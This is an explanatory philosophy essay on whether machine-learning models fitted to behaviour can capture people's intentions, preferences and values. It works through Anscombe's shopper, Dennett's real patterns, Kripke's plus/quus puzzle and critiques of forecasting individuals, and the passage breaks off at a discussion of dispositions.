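# Whether machine learning can capture human intentions or only patterns in past behaviour

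## The question, and the terms it needs

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out rules by hand. Many of these examples are records of what people did, such as the videos they watched, the diagnoses they made as radiologists or the text they wrote. The makers of these systems usually hope to do more than repeat past patterns. A video service may hope to recommend videos that viewers will be glad they watched, and a hospital may hope to get the diagnosis that a rested radiologist would give. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether a model fitted to what people did can also capture what they intend, prefer and care about. Sceptics hold that it can only continue past patterns, and some, such as the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, add that it reproduces the social structure behind them. Others answer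 that people constantly infer one another's aims from behaviour, and that a machine could do the same.

### How a model is fitted and scored

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the task of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Given a count of the whole population, it is easy to find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, which is to guess male for up to eight rings and female for nine or more. The rule still makes plenty of mistakes because the ring counts of the two sexes overlap so much. In practice nobody can count the whole population, so the rule has to come from a sample.

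Each example in the sample is a pair, an input x and the right answer y. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how far the model's output falls from the answer. Designers would like to minimise the expected loss over everything the model might meet, which statisticians call the risk. But they do not know the distribution that the data come from and have only samples of it, so, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, they minimise the average loss on the sample instead:

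(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Software works out which small change to the parameters would lower this average, makes the change, and repeats. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an image classifier from 1957, learned in a similar way, correcting the coefficients of its formula after each mistake. Since a model could reach a low loss by memorising its examples, designers hold some back from training and judge the model on those. Hardt and Recht say this test requires, in a sense, "more of the same", meaning consistent success on new data from the same source.

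Suppose a video service wants to forecast at eleven at night whether a viewer will still be watching at midnight. The model takes the service's stored data on the viewer's earlier sessions and outputs a probability p that the viewer stays. The answer y is 1 if the viewer stays and 0 if not, and the loss is (p − y)². On a night when the viewer stays, a forecast of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.16 and a forecast of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.0025, so fitting pushes p upwards. Fitting reduces the sum of these losses, each of which compares an output with something the viewer did.

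The reason is largely practical. A program can compare its output with a record of what someone did, but there is usually no record of what they wanted. This reliance on human behaviour extends even to medical imaging, where one would expect a more objective standard. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, point out that designers of X-ray software rarely have a physical truth to train on. They use a radiologist's diagnosis instead, and even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's opinion. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, and a model that repeats a tired radiologist's error is scored as correct.

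### One viewer, several kinds of wanting

Now let the viewer watch videos past midnight every night, and tell friends that they want to be asleep by eleven.

The viewer's behaviour is what they observably do, including watching videos and talking to their friends, but the service logs only the watching. A preference is an attitude that ranks one option or outcome above another, and a stated preference is one that someone reports in words, as the viewer does to their friends. The viewer's preference may not be steady. Over dinner they rank sleep above another hour of videos, but at half past eleven they rank the next video above sleep. An economist who follows revealed preference theory, which infers preferences from choices, would conclude from the log that the viewer prefers to stay up.

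An intention is a commitment to do something. It guides action and can exist before the person has taken any step. If the viewer decides at nine o'clock to put the phone away at a quarter to eleven, they have an intention, even if they are still holding the phone at one in the morning. The viewer may instead only wish to sleep earlier, as many people do, without ever having decided to. Intending to be asleep by eleven is also different from expecting to be, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built an account of intention on that difference.

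Values are the standards of what is good or worth caring about that a person uses to judge options, including their own preferences. The viewer may care about being patient with their children in the morning. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) contrasts values, which are supposed to be what people really care about, with preferences, which depend on people's current understanding of the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that people construct preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value but can be a poor substitute for it.

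Writers on AI often fail to distinguish these words. A survey of the field, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), found values, goals and preferences used interchangeably. The distinction matters for the viewer, because a helper would act differently depending on whether it followed the log, the remark to friends or the nine o'clock decision.

*Bedtime procrastination* (Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues, 2014) uses the term for staying up later than intended when nothing external prevents sleep. Because this definition includes an intention, a list of bedtimes cannot separate a procrastinator from someone who planned to watch a late film. The researchers therefore had to ask people, and they surveyed 177 online. *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* notes that people rate sleeping above average for enjoyment, which suggests that they are not deliberately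 avoiding it out of dislike.

### What a forecast gives, and what a helper needs besides

A correct forecast of how late this viewer will stay up is useful whether or not the viewer is happy about it. The service can use it to plan server capacity, and a friend could use it to avoid calling at seven in the morning.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, give a neat account of when a forecast is enough. A decision-maker chooses an action X₀, the world produces an outcome Y, and a known function π(X₀, Y) gives the payoff. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

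dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the first term. Umbrellas do not affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero, and a weather forecast provides the value of Y needed to work out what the umbrella is worth. Deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought requires the second term, because the dance is worth having only if it causes rain, and a forecast cannot show whether it does.

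Helping the viewer is closer to the rain dance, because it depends on what an action would change. Suppose the records show that on nights when the phone charges in the kitchen, the viewer is asleep by eleven. This is passive observation, which describes what happens when nobody intervenes. The viewer may leave the phone there only when already exhausted, so moving it on other nights might do little. Learning the effect of moving it requires either intervening, for instance by tossing a coin each evening to decide where the phone goes, or making assumptions about what causes what. Hardt and Recht give an example from public policy. Records can show whether 16-year-old drivers have more accidents than 18-year-olds, but records alone can't show whether raising the driving age by two years would reduce deaths, since the older drivers may simply have had more practice.

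In the umbrella and rain dance cases, the decision-maker already knows π, namely that getting wet is bad and drought is worse. A person asked to help the viewer does not yet know whether an early night counts as a gain. Kleinberg et al. illustrate the danger of guessing this from behaviour with an imaginary smart pantry that restocks according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has compromised by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that every bag gets eaten and starts ordering large ones. Its forecasts are correct, but the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) uses the term "forward model" for one that predicts what people will do from their preferences, and "inverse model" for one that infers their needs and desires from what they do. A system that is to help people generally needs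 an inverse model.

### Three claims inside one slogan

People who say that machine learning captures "only past behaviour" may mean that the data are old, that the data record what people did but not what they intended, or that training rewards a model for matching what people did even where it could infer what they intended. An argument for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

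All data are old, and this is often harmless. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used a register of births and deaths in Breslau to work out what life annuities should cost, and his table was usable for as long as people went on dying at about the same ages. Problems arise with distribution shift, a difference between the situations that supplied a model's training data and the situations in which people use it. If the viewer takes a job that starts at six, or the service stops playing the next video automatically, last month's nights become a poor guide. A helper who moves the phone to the kitchen also creates a shift, because the nights that follow no longer resemble the recorded ones. A shift can also occur when the data are recent, since a model fitted to teenagers may fail on pensioners the same day. Hardt and Recht report that even small natural variations in the source of the data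 can significantly worsen the predictions of current models. The complaint about age is therefore sometimes serious, but whoever makes it has to show that the relevant circumstances have changed by more than retraining can keep up with.

The complaint that data record people's acts and not their aims applies even to the most recent data. Kleinberg et al. argue that more of the same data will not resolve it, since predicting behaviour better does not in itself reveal more about a person's state of mind. They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander can convert the time an echo takes to return into a distance only by using the physics of how sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting behavioural data likewise requires a psychology that relates states of mind to acts. Submarines do navigate by sonar, so the comparison also suggests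 that inferring intentions from behaviour might be possible. Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing quick, automatic acts such as clicks with slower ones such as reading an article to the end, and surveying a small group of users to learn how their behaviour relates to what they want.

There is some recent evidence that partial inference works. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model groups scattered observations of a person's computer use and proposes motives that would explain them. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave its inferences 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for an earlier method, but 1.30 for accuracy, against the earlier method's 1.72. Twelve people then let the system observe their work for at least four days, and the actions it proposed based on the inferred motives did significantly better at meeting their underlying needs.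 The trial is small and relies on ratings, which are themselves something people report. Still, anyone who holds that actions can never reveal aims now has to explain such results, rather than simply point to the gap between actions and aims.

The complaint about training concerns what a model is scored against. Kleinberg et al. imagine a robot baseball umpire fitted to the calls of human umpires. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone that umpires call is shorter, wider and roughly oval. The robot would learn the oval, even though anyone can look up the rectangle, because its designers scored it against the calls. The same could happen with the video service. Suppose the viewer had typed a bedtime of eleven into the app's settings. That entry might help a model forecast the few nights on which the viewer stops early. But the loss measures only the accuracy of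 the forecast, and a service that ranks videos by expected watching time could use the stated bedtime to pick whatever is most likely to keep the viewer up.

Each fault needs a different repair. Retraining the model every night keeps the data fresh, but the data still contain only what viewers did. Asking viewers each week which nights they regret adds something closer to an aim, but this has no effect if the designers still score the model by minutes watched. Even a model scored on regret will go stale when the viewer's life changes.

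### From clicks to intentions

Designers did not always score programs this way. In the late 1950s a group around John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon rejected the numerical pattern-fitting of the Perceptron and tried to build intelligence from logic and explicitly written knowledge. Their approach dominated academic AI for decades and produced commercially successful "expert systems", which adapted poorly to new information. *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019) describes what replaced it, from the late 1990s on, as a series of shortcuts. Researchers stopped trying to model how a skill such as translation arises and instead exploited statistical correlations in large samples of it. They took these samples "from the wild", meaning the data already existed as a by-product of something else. To measure how well a program had done, they used an easily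 collected proxy in place of the user's verdict. A 1996 search-engine design, for example, deliberately recorded which results users followed instead of asking them which were good.

Cristianini objects that a click may reveal a weakness as easily as a preference, and that the program cannot tell which. In the same essay, Cristianini also acknowledges the advantages of the shortcuts. Decades of work on explicit rules had failed to produce good translation or image recognition, and users dislike giving feedback and are often not fully aware of what they need. The method is still in everyday use. When X published the code behind its feed in January 2026, the trade outlet PPC Land reported that the feed now relies on a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models.

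Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want, which a click log does not record. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one "which we really desire". Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". In their proposal, one model learns from the user's feedback to score outcomes, and a second system then learns to act in ways that score well. They explicitly assume that a machine can learn a user's intentions from data accurately enough, and their main reason is that most humans can do so. But giving feedback is also behaviour, so the scoring model still has to infer the user's intentions from what the user does.

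Intentions are also only one possible target. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes them from instructions, revealed preferences, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values, and notes that an intention can be irrational or misinformed. An assistant that followed the late-night viewer's instructions would play the next video when told to. One that followed their revealed preferences would have the video ready before they asked. One that followed their intention would stop at a quarter to eleven, if they had formed one that evening, and one that served their interests might stop even if they hadn't.

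## How intending to do something differs from predicting it

A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be predicting failure or announcing a plan to fail. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, used the sentence to show that grammar cannot separate the two. They differ in how the student would answer if asked why. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives two possible answers. A student who has failed every other test in the course can cite that record, which is evidence of another failure. A student who wants to annoy their parents can cite that wish, which is a reason to fail but not, on the face of it, evidence that they will.

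Speaks raises the difficulty that the rebellious student might answer "because I always do what I want", which looks like evidence. But this answer supports a prediction of failure only if the listener already assumes that the student intends to fail, so the distinction between intending and predicting still holds.

A person can also intend to do one thing and expect to do another. In the last section of her book, Anscombe considers cases where someone might say "I am not going to" to express an intention and "I am going to" to express a belief about the same act. The viewer who keeps watching videos past midnight could be such a case. They may sincerely intend to stop early tonight but expect, based on the last thirty nights, that they won't.

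### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose butter is on the shopper's list but he has put margarine in the basket. If the detective has written "butter", he should correct his list to match the basket. The shopper's list doesn't match the basket either, but it would be absurd for him to change "butter" to "margarine" on it. He needs to swap the margarine for butter so that the basket matches his list. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), explains that philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit".

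Anscombe described the shopper's mistake as one of performance, not judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), this description applies only where the person has no false belief about the means or about what is possible. If a tub labelled "butter" turns out to hold margarine, the shopper has misjudged what was in it. If the shop has run out of butter and he takes margarine instead, he may have made no mistake. In all of these cases, the detective would be correct to write "margarine".

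### Intending before doing anything

The philosopher Donald Davidson came to think that people can intend to do something before they have done anything about it. In 1963 he had treated talk of the intention behind an action as a way of redescribing the action in terms of the agent's desires and beliefs. By 1978 he had decided that this left out what he called "pure intending". For example, someone may intend to write a book review without yet having opened the book. Another person may not have opened it either, and have no intention of reviewing it. Their behaviour so far is the same, so a model that had only this behaviour to go on could not tell them apart.

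Some philosophers doubt that anyone can intend to do something without already acting on the intention in some way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson holds that to intend something is already to be in the course of doing it, even if only barely. This would explain why people can say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has taken any visible step. An intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow is a problem for Thompson's view, because it seems to need no preparation. George Wilson argues that someone who intends to act later is already doing something towards it, even if this is only keeping track of opportunities. On Wilson's view, every intention would come with some present activity, but shops and video services rarely record activity such as keeping track of opportunities.

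In Michael Bratman's 1987 account, an intention is a commitment, which the would-be reviewer has and the other person lacks. It requires more than desire, because people can want something badly without having settled on doing it. An intention controls what a person does when the time comes, and until then they tend to plan around it and not reopen the question. Such commitments let people decide in advance for moments when they are likely to decide badly, carry out projects that take months, and coordinate with others.

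Intentions also require consistency. If the viewer intends to be asleep by eleven and believes that this requires leaving the phone in the kitchen, they should either intend to leave it there or give up the plan. A viewer who merely expects to be asleep by eleven, because they are exhausted, doesn't have to do either. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, think that there are no special requirements of this kind, only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. But to the extent that people do plan around their intentions, an observer can find evidence of an intention before it is carried out. Hours before bedtime, a viewer who has decided on an early night may decline a call scheduled for half past ten or look for the kitchen charger.

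### Why a forecast cannot make a decision

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), considers people who study themselves the way the detective studies someone else. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit and then finds himself near the gaming table. The gambler can regard his resolution as a fact about his own psychology and estimate from his history how likely he is to keep it. This may give him an accurate answer to the question "What will I do?"

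But the gambler also has to decide what to do, and he can't settle that by looking at his record. He has to consider whether gambling is worth it, given his debts, his family and the pleasure he takes in the game. If he concludes that he will probably play and leaves the matter there, he has stopped deciding and treated as settled something that was still up to him.

Suppose that at nine o'clock the video service tells the viewer there is a 97% chance they will still be watching at midnight. The viewer would be wise to take this seriously. They might put the phone in the kitchen straight away because they expect to be weak later. Moran's argument allows for this, since they are forecasting their behaviour at midnight but deciding what to do at nine. But they cannot let the forecast replace a decision about whether to stop. A friend who hears the same figure doesn't face this difficulty and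 can simply believe it, because whether to stop is the viewer's decision.

### Whether a model's output could be an intention

These ideas suggest an argument against the hope that machine learning can capture what people intend:

1. A person's intention to do something does not rest on evidence that they will do it.
2. A model's output rests only on evidence, namely the examples that its designers fitted it to and whatever input it now has.
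3. So no output of the model is an intention of the person it models.

Philosophers who disagree about much else accept that people do not form intentions on the basis of sufficient prior evidence that they will act. Paul Grice noticed how odd it is to say "I intend to do it, but I might not", and many philosophers explain the oddity by saying that to intend something is partly to believe that one will do it. David Velleman goes further and calls intentions a kind of self-fulfilling expectation, but even he denies that people need sufficient evidence before forming them. He thinks the evidence comes with the intention, since someone who knows that they have decided, and that their decisions usually take effect, has good grounds for believing that they will act.

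Grice complained that forming beliefs in this way would make deciding "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He concluded that the belief must be separate from the intention, and that people infer it from knowing what they have decided. Bratman objects to Velleman's theory that if people have a general tendency to fulfil their own expectations, someone who expects to trip over a step should feel moved to trip. None of the three thinks that people form intentions by collecting evidence about what they will do.

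Evidence limits what people can intend. Davidson held that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible. But an example of Bratman's suggests that people can intend to do something they doubt they will do. A forgetful person may intend to post the bills on the way to work while doubting that they will remember.

The second premise needs a small correction, since a model's output also depends on its designers' choices, such as the loss function. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because a designer's choice is not a commitment of the viewer's either. The conclusion would also stand if the output matched the viewer's intention word for word. Suppose a grocer's software prints a list of what a customer will probably buy, and the customer takes it to the shop and buys what is on it. If the list were only a forecast, a listed item that the customer didn't buy would show that the software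 was wrong. The customer's decision to follow the list makes it a shopping list, though the words are the same, and an item they didn't buy is then something to go back for.

The conclusion is therefore true, but it is not enough to support the sceptics' case. A doctor's belief that a patient is in pain can be correct without itself being painful. In the same way, a model's output can correctly estimate an intention without being one. Suppose the detective starts a second page, headed "what he came for". He sees the shopper pick up margarine, glance at a piece of paper, put the margarine back and take butter. The detective correctly writes "butter" on the second page. He bases this page entirely on evidence, and if it differs from the shopper's list, he has to correct his page. The first premise concerns the basis on which people form their own intentions, and does not limit what others can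 find out about those intentions.

Speaks explains that, for Anscombe, a plain description of what someone is doing usually also gives some of their intentions. Someone we see reading, for example, generally intends to be reading. Speaks warns against inferring that intentions depend for their existence on the actions that reveal them. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons do not depend on the blips. Daniel Dennett and Davidson tie having an intention much more closely to being interpretable by others. If they are right, it is even easier to infer intentions from behaviour.

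Anscombe describes a harder case, in which a man moves his arm up and down to pump water into a house's supply. He knows the water is poisoned. He is moving his arm, pumping, refilling the supply and poisoning the people who live there, all at the same time. He says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. Anscombe asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. An observer who watched only his arm would be no better able to settle it.

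She does supply a test, though. Someone who does one thing to bring about another cannot go on as before with the same aim once they accept that it won't work. The observer could tell the man that the poison has lost its strength. If he believes this and stops pumping, he was probably pumping to poison someone, and if he keeps pumping as before, he probably was not. An observer can thus get evidence about an intention by changing what the person believes and watching what they do, which may reveal something that no amount of film of the pumping would.

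### What happens when the basket is the right answer

The detective put "butter" on his second page because he was trying to work out what the shopper wanted. A model may be designed for a different task. Suppose butter is on the shopper's list every week, but on three trips in ten he picks up margarine by mistake because the tubs look alike. A grocer fits a model to the receipts that outputs a probability that the shopper will buy margarine. The grocer scores it with the same squared loss used for the video service's forecasts, counting margarine as 1 and butter as 0.

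A model that followed the list would always output 0. Its average loss would be

0.3 × (0 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0)² = 0.3

A model that always output 0.3 would have an average loss of

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

Fitting therefore moves the output away from the list and towards the slip. Suppose the shopper slips every Friday evening, when he is tired, and at no other time. A model that also receives the day of the week as input can reduce its loss to zero by outputting 1 on Fridays and 0 on other days. Its predictions of margarine are then all correct, although the shopper would go back and change the tub if he noticed.

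The sceptical argument is still partly right. A model trained to predict what ends up in the basket is rewarded for reproducing a predictable slip, just as the robot umpire would be rewarded for calling the oval strike zone. If the grocer used the model to fill the shopper's orders automatically, he would repeat the slip and send margarine every Friday.

The grocer could instead ask some customers to share their shopping lists and score the model against those. Predicting margarine on a Friday would then count as an error. The model's output would still be like the detective's list, because it would be fitted to a record somebody else made, but that record would now be of what customers meant to buy.

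### Forecasting people like the weather

Even a model that accurately identified people's intentions would face a moral objection. Véliz (2026), in *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news*, argues that forecasting someone's future as we forecast the weather treats them as an inert object and ignores that they are an agent who has a say in what happens and can defy the odds.

Part of the argument is that a prediction about a person can change what that person does. A student whose teacher says "you're going to fail" may do worse for having heard it, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on whether it rains. Véliz gives this example in a podcast interview, McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), and describes many predictions as veiled commands. When the host, Tyler McBrien, asked why people could not both predict the future and prepare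 for it, Véliz agreed that they should do both and praised the use of AI to predict how molecules will interact, but distinguished forecasts about things from forecasts about people. In another interview, Véliz and Green's *Prophecy* (2026), Véliz also accepts forecasts about whole populations, for instance in public health. Véliz's objection is to forecasts about individuals, especially people applying for a job or facing a court.

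In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz also makes the stronger claim that when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because someone is determining what they will do. The extreme case is a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to predict. Véliz adds that predictions are never facts, because the future does not exist yet. *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review in The Philosopher of the book behind these essays, replies that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. That is true, but it does not settle whether there is already a fact about what an undecided person will do. A forecaster may not need such a fact. If the shopper buys butter on seven trips in ten, 70% is a reasonable forecast for the next trip, whether or not the outcome is already fixed.

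In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) tie the objection to particular wrongs. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him consulted a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. Loomis may well have received the same sentence without the score, so it is hard to say that the score harmed him. Rubel and colleagues argue that the court still failed to respect him as a person, because the company kept its method secret and he could not fully understand or contest a score that bore on his imprisonment.

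They also object to "herding", their term for treating people as parts of a group when they are owed individual treatment. Teresa Wagner taught physical education in Tennessee, where the state required schools to use test results in evaluating teachers. Her subject had no such test, so her evaluation used the school's average results in other subjects. When that average fell, she missed a bonus, although observers still rated her lessons as excellent.

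Neither complaint is about forecasting itself. Rubel and colleagues ask whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse it. The answer depends on how reliable the system is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, and how much is at stake. They suggest that teachers might accept even an unreliable score if they received it privately, as information about their own teaching. They also grant that committees and bureaucracies can commit the same wrongs without an algorithm. A further question, about legitimacy, is whether an institution may base a decision about someone on a forecast at all.

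Véliz's claim is broader, and everyday life offers many apparent counterexamples. A friend who knows that the viewer sleeps late does not ring at seven. The shopper's wife expects the usual mistake and underlines "butter" twice. Both are predicting what an individual will do, and both are being considerate. An accurate forecast also does not show that anyone is controlling the person. A colleague who always arrives at the station when she says she will is easy to predict because she does what she intends. On Bratman's account, making people predictable in this way is part of what intentions are for, since people can coordinate only if they can count on one another to carry out their plans.

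A defender of Véliz could reply that the viewer can correct the friend's forecast. If the viewer says "I've decided to get up at six tomorrow, so do ring", the friend has a new reason to ring and will probably do so. An applicant rejected by a hiring program may have no way to tell it that they have decided to change. This difference supports a narrower objection, to forecasters who take no account of what people say they have decided. Software can be at fault in this way, but so can an official with a paper file, or the friend, who might say "you always say that" and not ring.

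## Whether an intention is itself a pattern in behaviour

When the detective writes "butter" on his second page, he makes a claim about the shopper that goes beyond what is in the basket. Some philosophers think an intention is a pattern in what a person does and would do. On this view, a model that found the right pattern would have found the intention too. Sceptics about machine learning usually assume instead that an intention lies behind a person's behaviour and that observers see only its effects.

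### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's version of this view starts from how people predict one another. They take what he calls the intentional stance, treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires. They assume that the agent is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and expect it to act accordingly. If someone throws a brick at a man, an onlooker can easily predict that the man will duck, but nobody could get the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals along his nerves.

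The method also works on things that are not human. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett counts any object as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will act rationally, and some computers qualify. He considers any system that people can predict well this way to be a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

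But a way of talking can be useful without being true. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, responds by proposing that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. For example, a picture might have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, where each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, and sending the rule takes far fewer. If the printer got nine dots wrong, listing the exceptions would add about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to give the position of any dot, and the total would still be far below 900. If the printer had instead chosen every dot at random, the rule would save nothing.

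He then applies the test to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on if three are, and otherwise turns off. Mathematicians have proved that this grid could in principle hold a working computer, which could play chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict such a configuration perfectly, but would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for the best one, and would usually be right. The grid has no hidden parts, so someone who describes the configuration as trying to reach checkmate is describing a pattern in the cells.

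On this test, whether an intention can be found in the data depends on how much of a person's behaviour they cover. "Butter, but margarine on Fridays" describes the shopper's receipts very briefly without mentioning an intention. Suppose the data also include his shopping lists, the times he noticed the wrong tub and went back, and his grumbling at breakfast on Saturdays. Then "He wants butter and mixes up the tubs when he is tired" describes all of it, while a description that left out what he wants would need a separate rule for each habit.

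Data can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both usually predict her behaviour correctly and blame noise when they fail, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. If she does, as Brown predicted, Jones may still have been right just as often on other occasions. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for instance if it requires Ella to have mistaken the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. But if Dennett is right, a model will sometimes fail to recover a person's intention because there is no single correct answer.

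### Davidson's charitable interpreter

Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a complete stranger without a dictionary or a bilingual guide, using only what the stranger says and does and what is going on at the time. This is difficult because acts depend on beliefs and desires together, so any desire can fit any act if the beliefs are strange enough. A man who puts margarine in his basket may want margarine, or he may want butter and have mistaken the tub. He may even hate margarine and believe that shops use baskets to collect unwanted goods.

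Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is largely rational and has largely true beliefs. He adapted it from W. V. Quine, who had advised translators that a translation is probably wrong if it has the speaker saying something startlingly false. Charity rules out the strange belief about baskets. The interpreter can still attribute mistakes to the stranger, but only if the stranger usually succeeds. Because the shopper usually gets what he wants, the detective can say that Friday was a mistake.

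Davidson thought interpreters must make this assumption, because without it they could not find beliefs or desires in anyone. He was also less troubled than Dennett by rival interpretations, which he compared to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett rejected the comparison because Brown and Jones would bet on different outcomes, while people using different temperature scales would not.

### Armstrong's shared stance

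Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, draws a more radical conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. For Armstrong, "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation that people adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett interprets people to predict their behaviour, whereas Armstrong wants to find out what they want in order to satisfy it. An interpretation may serve one purpose well and the other badly.

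People rarely notice that they are interpreting, because evolution has given them what Armstrong calls an "empathy machine", which leads them to read much the same preferences into one another. An AI without one might predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and therefore that the late-night viewer wants every late night. Armstrong says this AI "would not be wrong", relying on a theorem that many combinations of wants and errors fit the same behaviour.

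A commenter called Veedrac objects that they really prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied it would be factually wrong. They also compare preferences to temperature. People can choose any scale, even one on which the numbers fall as things get hotter, but some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong replies that it is enough for people to have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can identify through empathy and reflection. An AI would need to interpret as humans do before it could identify the same preferences.

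Veedrac's comparison works only if something other than the choice of scale determines which of two outcomes a person prefers. For temperature, the direction of heat flow determines which of two objects is hotter. Veedrac suggests that preferences are determined by how people feel, which is a fact about their minds rather than a pattern in their behaviour.

### Plus and quus

All the pattern views face a problem that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules and published in 1982. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

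x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Sum | Her past answer | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 + 31 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | none | 125 | 5 |

If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. She may object that she learned a general rule, such as "put the two heaps together and count them". But she has applied that rule to only a limited number of heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

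Kripke called the suggestion "absolutely wild", but thought that some fact must refute it if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows the speaker a perfect memory and full access to her own mind, and still asks which fact makes it true that she meant plus. The argument extends to intentions, because an intention also divides future acts into those that fulfil it and those that don't. Everything the shopper has done so far fits an intention to buy butter, but also an intention to buy butter until the end of next year and margarine after that.

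A model that had learned plus and a model that had learned quus would both have zero loss on the woman's past sums. Testing them on sums held back from training would not distinguish them, because those numbers are also below 57. Infinitely many rules fit any record, however long, but give different answers for the next case. Something besides the examples must therefore help determine how a model continues. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) conclude that a language model's success on a benchmark does not by itself show that it has learned the rule.

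But the same is true of people. A child learns to add from a limited number of examples, and the teacher decides that the child has understood after seeing only a limited number of answers. A sceptic who thinks people can recognise intentions and machines cannot needs to name something that people use and machines lack. Armstrong's empathy machine is one candidate, but Kripke's argument contains none.

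Quine and Nelson Goodman had already raised similar problems. Quine imagined a translator who has to learn an unknown language purely by watching its speakers. He argued that no translation would be uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. In Goodman's problem, which is about prediction, something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Until that date, every green emerald anyone has seen is also grue, so the evidence supports the prediction that emeralds will turn blue as much as the prediction that they will stay green.

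Kripke drew these comparisons himself, and *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* criticises them for making it hard to see what is original in the argument. Unlike Quine's translator, who has only behaviour to go on, Kripke's sceptic may look inside the mind. Waiting until Goodman's date will show whether emeralds turn blue, but waiting for the woman's answer to 68 + 57 is less conclusive, because someone who meant quus could say "125" by mistake.

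### What could rule out quus

A natural reply is that the pattern includes what the woman would have done. If she would always have answered 125 when asked for 68 + 57, she did not mean quus. Philosophers call such tendencies dispositions.

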